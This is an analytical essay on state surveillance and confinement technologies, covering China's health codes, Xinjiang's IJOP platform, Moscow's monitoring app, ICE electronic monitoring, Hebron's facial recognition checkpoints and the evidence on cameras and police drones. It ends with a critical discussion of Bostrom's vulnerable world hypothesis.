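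The red codes delayed the depositors without stopping them. Thornton reports that several thousand gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that July, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them and put dozens in hospital. The next day, officials announced they would start repaying the smallest depositors.

### The design choice behind it

Officials in Zhengzhou could do this because each person's colour was stored on a server that local staff could edit, and the phone only displayed it. The system evidently let them enter a red code without a positive test or other medical evidence. Because the code was tied to a national ID number, staff could match it against a list of bank customers as easily as against a list of patients.

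A later improvement probably made the abuse worse. Travellers had complained about registering for a new code in every region, so the central government told regions to share data and accept each other's codes by February 2021. As a result, a rating entered in Henan could turn a code red in Shandong, hundreds of kilometres away, where nobody had reason to think the holder was ill.

China had rules against this. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, a review of Chinese practice, mentions official notices that barred the use of pandemic data for other purposes. The five Zhengzhou officials had also broken Henan's own regulations on changing codes. These rules gave investigators grounds for punishment, but the depositors had already missed their protest. After the scandal, the State Council, China's cabinet, restated that the codes were only for pandemic control, according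 to Chen (2024).

Staff need some power to change a colour, since someone has to correct a wrong red code like the Tianjin student's. A safer design would let staff turn a code green but require a test result or a case number before they could turn one red, and would show the user the reason. Feng and Zhang might still have found a doctor willing to invent 1,317 cases, but that would have involved more people and left more evidence.

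### What happened to the codes

On 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after protests in many cities against the zero-COVID policy, China's central government ended health code checks in most public places. Hospitals, care homes and schools could keep them for a while. On 13 December it shut down a separate national app that had recorded which cities people visited, and the phone companies that supplied the app's data said they would delete the data.

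Local governments ended their health codes in different ways. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, deleted a first batch of one billion pieces of data in March 2023 while an outside auditor and a notary watched. Thornton, writing a few months later, found that few places had done the same. Shanghai took its health code offline but kept nearly all the other functions of the app that contained it. Delegates to the national legislature and its advisory body proposed that governments delete or anonymise any data they still held. Without a national audit, outsiders can't tell how much data governments have deleted.

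Guangdong province had already introduced a successor in September 2022, when its police launched a QR residence code that links a person's ID number and address. Thornton reports that registered residents, migrants and foreigners must all have one. Holders can use it to enter libraries, museums and hospitals, which is convenient, but Thornton warns that it also gives officials an easy way to exclude anyone they object to.

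Public anger has sometimes stopped this kind of function creep. In September 2020 Suzhou tested an addition to its health code that gave people points for good behaviour, such as obeying traffic rules and volunteering. The city planned to give high scorers priority access to public services. Critics asked how children and the elderly were supposed to earn points, and a law professor said the idea brought him out in a cold sweat. Suzhou ended the test after three days.

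The grid system, which was 16 years old when the pandemic began, outlasted the health codes. Beijing told its neighbourhood organisations to set up fully digital service centres, and Shanghai planned more and better staff for its own. The ID numbers, the phone apps and the workers who checked the codes' colours are all still in place, so China could bring back a health code far faster than most countries could build one.

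### Moscow's selfies

Software can also confine people one at a time. In April 2020, Moscow began requiring COVID-19 patients who were recovering at home to install an app called Social Monitoring, and later extended the requirement to people with other respiratory symptoms. The app tracked the phone's location and required selfies at unpredictable times to prove that the patient was with the phone. If the patient didn't send one in time, the system fined them 4,000 roubles, then about $55.

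By late May the app had between 60,000 and 70,000 users, and the city had issued them about 54,000 fines. Some people received several. Human Rights Watch collected complaints from Muscovites who said they had never left home. Some had slept through a request in the middle of the night, others had trouble with the app, and one woman who was fined was bedridden. The city cancelled some of the fines after complaints.

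The rule treated a missing photograph as proof that someone had gone out, but the patient could equally have been asleep, or the phone's battery flat, or the app crashed. Repeated checks make a wrongful fine more likely. Suppose the app asks for two photographs a day for 14 days, and each request has a 2 per cent chance of failing for an innocent reason. A patient who never goes out then has a 0.98²⁸, or about 57 per cent, chance of getting through all 28 requests, and about a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one fine.

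Moscow's aim was reasonable, since infected people who went shopping could have passed on a fatal infection. The city could have phoned patients who missed a photograph and fined only those who didn't answer or weren't at home. But calls would have required staff, and the automatic fines were meant to reduce the need for them, so patients had to prove their innocence after being fined, while they were ill.

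### Tags and apps for migrants

The United States has monitored migrants electronically since 2004 through the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it for people awaiting a court decision or deportation. BI Incorporated, part of the private prison company GEO Group, runs it. Most participants use a phone app, SmartLINK, which compares a selfie with a stored photograph and records the phone's location at each check-in. Others wear a GPS ankle tag, which records their location continuously. ICE officers choose the level of monitoring and can tighten or relax it.

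At the beginning of 2026 the programme covered roughly 180,000 people, about half its late-2022 peak, but the monitoring has become harsher. In June 2025 ICE told its staff to put ankle tags on participants whenever possible, and the number of people wearing them then rose. A tag is visible to employers and neighbours, takes hours to charge, and can hurt the skin.

Supporters describe the programme as an alternative to detention. It costs less than $5 a day per person, compared with about $150 for a detention bed, and participants can live with their families, work if they have a permit, and find a lawyer. ICE and its contractor also report that nearly all participants attend their court hearings. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that ICE didn't collect enough data to assess how well the programme works, partly because it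 stopped tracking people once they left.

Monitoring replaces detention only if the people monitored would otherwise have been detained. Critics argue that ICE would have released many of them without a tag or app, so the programme extends control to more people instead of reducing detention. The totals fit this view better than the official one. Between early 2021 and late 2022, the number of people under monitoring roughly quadrupled while the number in detention also rose, though this is weak evidence because more migrants were arriving and pandemic limits on detention were easing. In the year to January 2026, however, the number in detention grew from about 40,000 to about 70,000 while the number under monitoring hardly changed. Congress had provided $45 billion for detention in July 2025, and ICE used it to detain more people.

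Monitoring can also make detention easier, because the agency knows where to find people who follow the programme's rules. In 2025, ICE arrested people who had come to its offices, or its contractor's, for scheduled check-ins.

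## What happened where identification, checkpoints and detention were joined?

In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, the police data system that recognised people at checkpoints also produced lists of residents for officials to detain. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that up to a million people were held in "political education" camps there.

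The safety mandate was counter-terrorism. In 2014 the Chinese government launched its Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism in Xinjiang, after several years of attacks. Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2009. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The worst of these attacks came in 2014, when a group with knives killed 31 people at Kunming's railway station and bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi.

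China's embassy in London has said that terrorists killed thousands of people in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and that there were no attacks in the next three years. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the government tightly controls information about violence there. Officials say they arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists between 2014 and early 2019. But Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that people can get into trouble for wearing a veil or an "abnormal" beard. The arrest figure therefore doesn't show how many of those people had planned to hurt anyone.

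### What the police collected

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system in Xinjiang that collects records on residents and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplies it. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officers use to communicate with the system, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the servers. They could see what officers had to enter and what tasks officers received, but not how the central software worked.

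Much of the data came from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an ID card to buy petrol. Officials collected the rest by hand. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit people at home, and the app prompted its users to record a person's height, blood type, car colour, religion and politics. Every record carried the person's national ID number, so the software could match records exactly, whereas data fusion systems elsewhere often have to estimate which ones belong together.

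### From an alert to an arrest

If a household uses more electricity than the system treats as normal, an officer gets an "investigative mission" on the app, with the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu that includes renovation, new appliances, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation", which counts as suspicious. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. The rule has some basis, because a bomb-maker's workshop might well use a lot of power, but far more people have new appliances than make bombs.

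The system also issued missions when it could no longer track a phone or car, or when someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, left their home district or stayed abroad too long. Some people came under suspicion without having done anything themselves, for example because a relative had opened a new phone account. Human Rights Watch found that most of these rules took the form "if a, then b", but couldn't tell whether the central system used more sophisticated methods.

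Officers could also classify people themselves, using a list of 36 types. The list included people who knew how to weld and make explosives, and relatives of people who had blown themselves up. But it also included people who had gone to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", given up their smartphone or seldom used their front door. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. A woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he was in Xinjiang. He told them it had come preinstalled, and she sent him the receipt for the phone. The authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

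Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly recorded people's phone identifiers, in addition to checking ID cards or faces. When the system recognised somebody of interest, the app told officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately.

A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim could go anywhere for the first week after his release from a police detention centre. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police escorted him to a station. An officer told him they updated the list every day and advised him to keep away from public places. Others could not leave their home district, or found that their relatives' ID cards set off alarms too. This was guided containment, as with the health codes, but residents had no colour to check before leaving home. The restrictions also varied in severity, so the authorities could confine people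 they distrusted without stopping the movement of other workers, which the economy needed.

### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ published a secret manual for running the camps and four secret bulletins about the IJOP. One of these, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. In that week the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 people to "education and training", meaning the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. These outcomes add up to 23,993, so the bulletin doesn't account for about 400 of those flagged.

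Officials detained about two-thirds of the people the system had flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* makes the stronger claim that officials thought almost everyone on the list was worth detaining. This seems fair if we include the 5,508 people they couldn't detain yet, which brings the total to 90 per cent. Some people on the list had moved away. Others were dead, and someone else was using their documents. Students and public officials were "difficult to handle".

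The embassy called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres that helped prevent terrorism, and that trainees could go home regularly. Under the manual, staff must double-lock the dormitory doors, prevent escapes during toilet breaks and keep people for at least a year, although some former detainees say they got out sooner.

Good evidence suggests the documents are real. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, found that they matched the official templates exactly. Two people who had seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, recognised it on the papers, according to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*. ICIJ later reported that Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman, had told a Dutch newspaper that she had received and shared secret Chinese government documents. Evidence from other sources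 is helpful because Mulvenon's employer worked for American government agencies and another reviewer, the German researcher Adrian Zenz, is a prominent critic of Beijing.

Some of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses. Uyghurs living abroad identified 18 of the detainees as close relatives. According to the spreadsheet, the IJOP had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and it listed the length of each call to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered, which is strong evidence that the spreadsheet is genuine.

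Another leak in 2022, the Xinjiang Police Files, included police spreadsheets of detainees and speeches by senior officials. Zenz authenticated them in a peer-reviewed paper, according to VOA.

### How much did the software decide?

Some evidence suggests that the software determined much of what happened to people. The bulletin told local officials to choose among criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and surveillance according to the tags the platform had attached to a person, and several tags together could lead to a harsher measure. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), states that early versions of the system wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but that police had orders to follow it without question. Mulvenon told ICIJ that the system substituted artificial intelligence for human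 judgement.

But the same bulletin's figures for each prefecture suggest that officials' decisions still affected who was detained. In Hotan, officials detained about 92 per cent of the people the system flagged that week, either in camps or on criminal charges. In Kizilsu, another of the four prefectures, they detained about 32 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Kizilsu listed almost a third of its names as impossible to detain for now, compared with only 7 per cent in Hotan. The mix of tags may also have differed. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain if the software alone decided what happened to people.

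Quotas also affected who was arrested. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that the authorities at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. Later every locality had a quota, so they began to arrest people at random, including drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people who were lazy, and accused them of extremism. ICIJ cites reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40 per cent of the adults. A system that flags far too many people is more useful to an officer filling such a quota than an accurate one.

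The Aksu spreadsheet fits this account. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10 per cent of the detentions, and they didn't accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because a relative or other contact had shared forbidden material or was already in detention.

The officers who visited people at home had some discretion, and they used it sometimes against the people they visited and sometimes in their favor. They could mark someone as suspicious, and in the early days the police and village committee would then come and take that person away. Later, the same official said, he and his colleagues rarely did this. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they entered that in the app and left. They were exhausted, and some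 may have felt guilty. Their carelessness probably saved some villagers from the camps, although careless human review usually harms the people under review. It was risky for the officials, because the app scored their work and the campaign also detained officials who seemed disloyal.

The system also depended on a large workforce. Zenz and James Leibold, an Australian scholar, counted more than 90,000 police and security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year after Chen Quanguo became its party secretary in August 2016. The people hired staffed the checkpoints and the new street-corner police stations. Prosecutors and courts seem to have had no part in sending people to the camps, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

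China could have interned a great many people without the IJOP, as other states did before computers. The software probably changed who was in danger. A neighbour or a policeman could notice a beard, but nobody could have found Ms. T's four phone calls without a machine to search the records. The Command's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports a similar search, which found at least 4,122 people who had each opened and closed an account with the same ID card three or more times. The party's leaders decided that such activity was grounds for suspicion, and the software made it easy to search for.

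### Xinjiang since 2020

Officials soon used the data for other purposes. By 2020 they were using the IJOP to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model party members. In Turpan they used it to select politically reliable people for "labour transfers", often coerced, to factories elsewhere in China. The system may also have spread beyond the region, since a procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, a city with many Hui Muslims, for nearly $43 million. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish how the police there use it.

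Officials announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". Journalists and researchers have since found that the authorities closed some camps and turned others into ordinary detention centres, while courts gave many Uyghurs long prison sentences. Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 saw fewer checkpoints and less razor wire. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity, a finding China rejects. Much less is known about how the IJOP works today, because most of the leaked files date from 2017 to 2019.

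### Police, courts and prisons across China

Ryan and colleagues describe how AI is spreading through criminal justice in the rest of China. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded their report, and ASPI gets much of its income from the Australian government. Most of their evidence on policing and justice comes from state media, local government announcements and procurement notices. Officials and vendors like to boast about new technology, so it matters whether anyone else has seen a system working.

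Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two outside academics who had inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021. They found that the system's advice on arrest, detention and bail used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the final recommendation but did not disclose the data, the model or the model's accuracy.

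Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained language models to recommend charges and sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and fill in an approval form. In both examples, being more lenient than the model requires extra work. Defendants have little chance to correct a mistake later, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

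For other systems, the evidence of use comes mainly from the people who run them:

- Police in Hangzhou say that their platform recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.
- The "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, monitors things like emergency calls and rubbish violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras.
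- In Shenzhen, a system announced in 2024 drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases for judges to confirm.
- Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a face-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who look angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Whether software can reliably read anger from a face is doubtful.

Some of the most striking claims are about officials' stated goals. In 2023, Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, invited suppliers to build a platform that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered and "intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking and street vendors. Baidu won the contract, but Ryan and colleagues couldn't establish how the enforcement works in practice. Shenzhen's plan to extend its drafting system to all types of case is also only a goal. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added the language model DeepSeek to their platforms, but Ryan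 and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at an early stage.

They conclude that AI increases the existing dangers of Chinese justice without creating new kinds. I would give more weight to the narrower finding that a court system which hardly ever acquits anyone now uses advice that defendants can't examine.

### Hebron's checkpoints

In the West Bank city of Hebron, Israeli soldiers use facial recognition to decide whether Palestinians may walk to their own homes. About 33,000 Palestinians and several hundred Israeli settlers live in H2, the part of the city under Israeli military control. *Automated Apartheid* (Amnesty International, 2023) describes a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints there. A camera scans each Palestinian's face, and the software compares it with a database that contains only Palestinians. If it finds no match, it adds the face and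 the person cannot pass. Soldiers may also stop someone whose record shows that the army wants to question or arrest them.

In Hebron, soldiers can stop someone because the software doesn't recognise them, whereas London police using facial recognition cameras let unrecognised people walk on. The main error to worry about in Hebron is therefore a failure to recognise a resident. If this happened in 1 per cent of scans, a resident who crossed a checkpoint twice a day would have trouble about once every seven weeks, though a soldier could presumably resolve some of these cases by checking an ID card.

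Amnesty relied on residents' accounts and on testimony from soldiers, some of it collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group of former soldiers who oppose the occupation. It didn't inspect the software. The Israeli army told The New York Times in 2023 that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while trying hard to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives, and that it couldn't discuss its capabilities. Soldiers and settlers do face a real threat in Hebron, where many of the stabbings in the wave of attacks that began in late 2015 took place. But settlers don't go through this face check, so the system restricts people by population as well as by any danger they pose.

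Soldiers can also confine people without facial recognition. According to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, the army put about 750 families in 11 neighbourhoods of Hebron's H2 area under curfew after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Two weeks later, the army began to let them out three days a week, for an hour in the morning and an hour in the evening. Residents whom facial recognition identified correctly were not exempt from the curfew.

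The army took facial recognition into Gaza during the war that followed. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that soldiers had used it at checkpoints on roads Palestinians were taking to flee south, and that some Israeli officers said it had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha at one of these checkpoints in November 2023. He said they beat him during interrogation, then released him after two days and told him it had been a mistake.

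### Proposals for screened zones in Gaza

In July 2025 Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, proposed a "humanitarian city" on the ruins of Rafah, in southern Gaza, with the stated aim of separating civilians from Hamas. Israeli forces would screen about 600,000 Palestinians for Hamas members and would not let those they admitted leave. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, said it would be a concentration camp. Israel had not built it when a ceasefire began that October.

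American officials then planned smaller compounds in the part of Gaza that Israeli troops still held. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that each might house 20,000 to 25,000 people who had passed Israeli security checks, and that some Israeli officials wanted to stop residents from leaving, at least at first. In January 2026 The Guardian described planning documents for a community near Rafah that would receive money from the United Arab Emirates. Its residents would have to provide biometric data and undergo security vetting. At that point the compounds were still plans and had no residents.

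The ceasefire left Israeli troops holding just over half of Gaza, behind a boundary called the "yellow line" that they marked with yellow concrete blocks. Soldiers repeatedly shot at Palestinians who crossed or came close to it, without needing to identify them.

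## Do these systems make people safer, and could a grave danger justify them?

China says terrorist attacks in Xinjiang stopped after 2016. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the police data system prevented any, because China introduced the camps and the extra police at the same time. To measure a system's effect, researchers have to compare places that have it with similar places that don't.

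Evaluations of these systems have to measure outcomes, such as deaths, injuries and crimes, rather than activity, such as fines, arrests, flights and minutes saved. Activity can fall as safety improves, since a speed camera that deterred every speeding driver would produce no fines.

### Speed cameras and CCTV

The best evidence that automated enforcement makes people safer comes from speed cameras. Cecilia Wilson and colleagues (2010) collected 35 studies in a Cochrane review, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer near the cameras after they were introduced. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent.

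None of these studies was a randomised trial, and comparing crashes before and after a camera is installed can exaggerate its effect, because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Suppose a junction averages four crashes a year but has eight in one unlucky year, and the city installs a camera. The next year's total will probably be closer to four whatever the camera does, so the camera will seem to have halved the danger. In the meta-analysis *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, Høye (2014) estimates that fixed cameras cut all crashes by 20 per cent and fatal ones by 51 per cent, but warns that such chance drops may inflate the second figure. The "kangaroo jumps" happen when drivers brake for the camera and then speed up again. Systems that measure average speed over a long stretch of road avoid this problem, and Høye found that they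 reduced deadly and serious crashes by 56 per cent.

Carnis and Blais (2013) studied monthly national figures from before and after France installed its first cameras, and estimated that the programme lowered the death rate per vehicle by 21 per cent. National figures largely avoid the unlucky-junction problem, but France also toughened its traffic penalties in 2003, so the cameras may not account for the whole reduction. Even half that effect would be a large benefit from a system whose usual penalty is a fine sent by post.

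CCTV has a smaller effect. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at 37 per cent, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. This may be because thieves can take cameras into account when choosing a car, while people in drunken fights probably don't. Cameras that someone actively watched reduced crime more than cameras that only recorded. That supports using software to watch the footage, but most of these studies are about human operators, and France's Olympic trial suggests that software can't yet be relied on to do the same job.

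I know of no controlled study of whether live facial recognition in London reduces crime. The 1,500 or so arrests in 2026 measure police activity rather than crime, and some of those people would have been caught anyway. Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities and found that homicide and other serious violence fell where police adopted facial recognition of any kind. But cities choose when to adopt it, often along with other changes, so the technology may not have caused the fall. The Met could get much better evidence cheaply by listing suitable crime hotspots and randomly choosing which ones its vans visit.

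### Baltimore's surveillance aircraft

Baltimore tried to evaluate its aerial surveillance system from the start. On 1 May 2020 the police began a 180-day trial of aircraft that filmed the city. The trial covered murders, non-fatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The Schaefer Center's *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (2020) describes the plan for four outside organisations to assess the system.

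The cameras recorded outdoor movement second by second in daylight, but people in the pictures were too blurred to recognise. Analysts therefore followed a suspect from the crime scene until he or his car passed a street camera or number-plate reader that could identify him. This worked only when a plane was in the air and its cameras covered the right part of the city. The police planned to use three planes, started with one, added another almost two months later and never used a third. According to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small Improvements* (2021), the planes provided evidence in only 10 per cent of the crimes they were meant to help solve.

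The Baltimore police's early figures on aerial surveillance look encouraging but are weak evidence that it helps solve crimes. According to the Daily Herald, 17 of the 81 cases with aerial analysis had led to an arrest (21 per cent), compared with 16 per cent of the other 697. At the lower rate, the 81 cases would have produced 13 arrests, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance. For homicides, CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* gives closure rates of just under 32 per cent with aerial evidence and 18 per cent without, but the first rate is based on only 22 cases, seven of which were closed.

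Police solve many crimes within hours, without needing a plane, so RAND made a fairer comparison by looking only at cases still open after a day. Police solved those cases with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months.

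Solving eleven shootings and robberies matters a great deal to the victims, but the preliminary report couldn't establish whether the city became safer. Criminals might have moved their activity to the night, when the planes didn't fly, or detectives might have neglected cases without aerial footage. The programme also reduced the privacy of everyone who went outdoors. New York University's Policing Project audited it and concluded, according to 1619 Education, that the police had probably broken their own assurances by tracking some residents over several days and keeping images for more than 45 days.

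### What faster drones achieve

Police drones arrive quickly. In Chula Vista in 2024, they reached the most urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes on average, compared with nearly 8 minutes for patrol cars, according to Government Technology. Fernández reports that the department also claims an average of 97 seconds, presumably because that figure is timed from a different point or includes other calls.

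The first randomised trial of drones as first responders took place in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, from the University of South Carolina, describes the results from 652 deployments. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, and patrols a median of 12.3 minutes. The drone arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer in almost half the deployments, and the pilot decided that no officer needed to go in 19.5 per cent. Response times also improved on calls that didn't get a drone, which suggests the drones freed up officers for other work.

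Part of the time saved comes from listening to 911 calls live, as Chula Vista's operators do. Scott Mourtgos, who led the research and spent 20 years as a police officer, also studied Philadelphia's drones. They worked best on calls like shoplifting or vandalism in progress, where they arrived about two minutes faster than usual, according to Fernández. The researchers said their data couldn't show whether the speed was worth the money and the loss of privacy.

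It is unclear how much two minutes matter when only a camera arrives. A drone can't stop a fight or bandage a wound, although its video can show an officer that a reported gun is an umbrella. Medical drones offer a useful comparison because they can deliver a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, and each minute without help cuts the odds of survival by about 10 per cent. In a Swedish study of 58 deployments, drones arrived before the ambulance two-thirds of the time, by a median of 3 minutes and 14 seconds, according to KFF Health News. But the outlet's *Rescue from above* (2024) found little conclusive evidence that medical drones improved patients' health. If a benefit is hard to show even for cardiac arrest, police need more than arrival times to show that their drones make people safer.

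Evidence is lacking on whether these systems reduce crime. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), written for the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, accepts that drones arrive three to five minutes sooner. But it found no peer-reviewed study showing that they reduce crime, and only anecdotes about reducing the use of force. It reports that San Francisco's progress in solving crimes slowed sharply for the types of crime that got the most drone flights and sped up for other types.

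I wouldn't rely on that last comparison, which Maftah herself calls descriptive. The drop comes entirely from assault, whose clearance rate had risen by an implausible 264 per cent the year before. The other group's gain depends just as heavily on a sudden jump in arson. If we leave out assault and arson, the crimes with many drone flights do better than the other group.

Vendors' numbers are no better. Flock Safety claims to have helped "solve" a million crimes in a year, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, but a case file can include a plate reading even if detectives would have solved the case without it. A registered San Francisco study, *Trial Phoenix*, has a good design, randomly assigning drones to suitable lower-priority calls for 90 days. But its main outcomes are waiting time, response time and how each call ends,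 so it won't show whether crime falls. A draft letter in Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026) asks the city to choose its measures, including officers' injuries and the share of crimes solved, before buying anything, and to record baseline figures before using drones.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Benefits of this size can justify a speed camera, but not watching everybody all the time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger that might justify that. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

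Bostrom's clearest example is what he calls "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with common materials, some people would have done it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

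The default condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that states strongly disapprove of, states can't reliably solve serious coordination problems among themselves, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the third part quickly enough. The remaining options are much stronger preventive policing against small groups and stronger global governance against dangers that come from states.

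Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send help. The system blurs intimate images and hides faces and names unless investigators need them. Bostrom suggests that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output. For 8 billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year.

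The name "freedom tag" is plainly ironic, and Bostrom doesn't propose building the system now. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He says that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life. Even building the system as a precaution, to switch on only if a black ball appeared, would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it.

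### Does the argument hold?

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. The record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo partly supports him. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, which was terrible but far short of 15 per cent of humanity. Still, past data can't rule out danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it is reasonable to worry about engineered diseases.

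*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes two other objections, that few people want a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing regardless. The first is weaker than it seems, because in the easy-nukes case a few people could cause one. The second is more promising, since a government that could watch everyone on Earth could presumably also stop a few laboratories from pursuing a dangerous line of research.

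Narrower controls are the strongest alternative to watching everyone, and they have already done much to contain nuclear weapons. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium without needing to monitor what most people do at home. Similarly, some companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the requested sequence. This approach works as long as the weapon needs a rare material, machine or skill. It would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household goods, and only then would the case for watching everyone be strong. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on a black ball of this kind, and nobody has shown that such a weapon is coming.

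Surveillance might also miss someone planning a catastrophe. Suppose 100 groups try to cause one over a century, and the system stops each with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that it stops all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That is far better than no protection, but it leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one group gets through. Because plotters are so rare, nearly all the alarms would be false. The system also couldn't protect people from a government that controls it, and a single large country that stayed out would leave a gap, which is why Bostrom's argument also requires global governance.

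The most serious objection is that these systems could do as much harm as the dangers they are meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter called *The totalitarian threat* (2008), considers how a totalitarian state could last. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing he can say about such regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. Caplan thinks freer countries abroad also helped, because people could see a better life elsewhere. A world government would have no such neighbours, and good enough surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He also warned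 that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about a totalitarian one.

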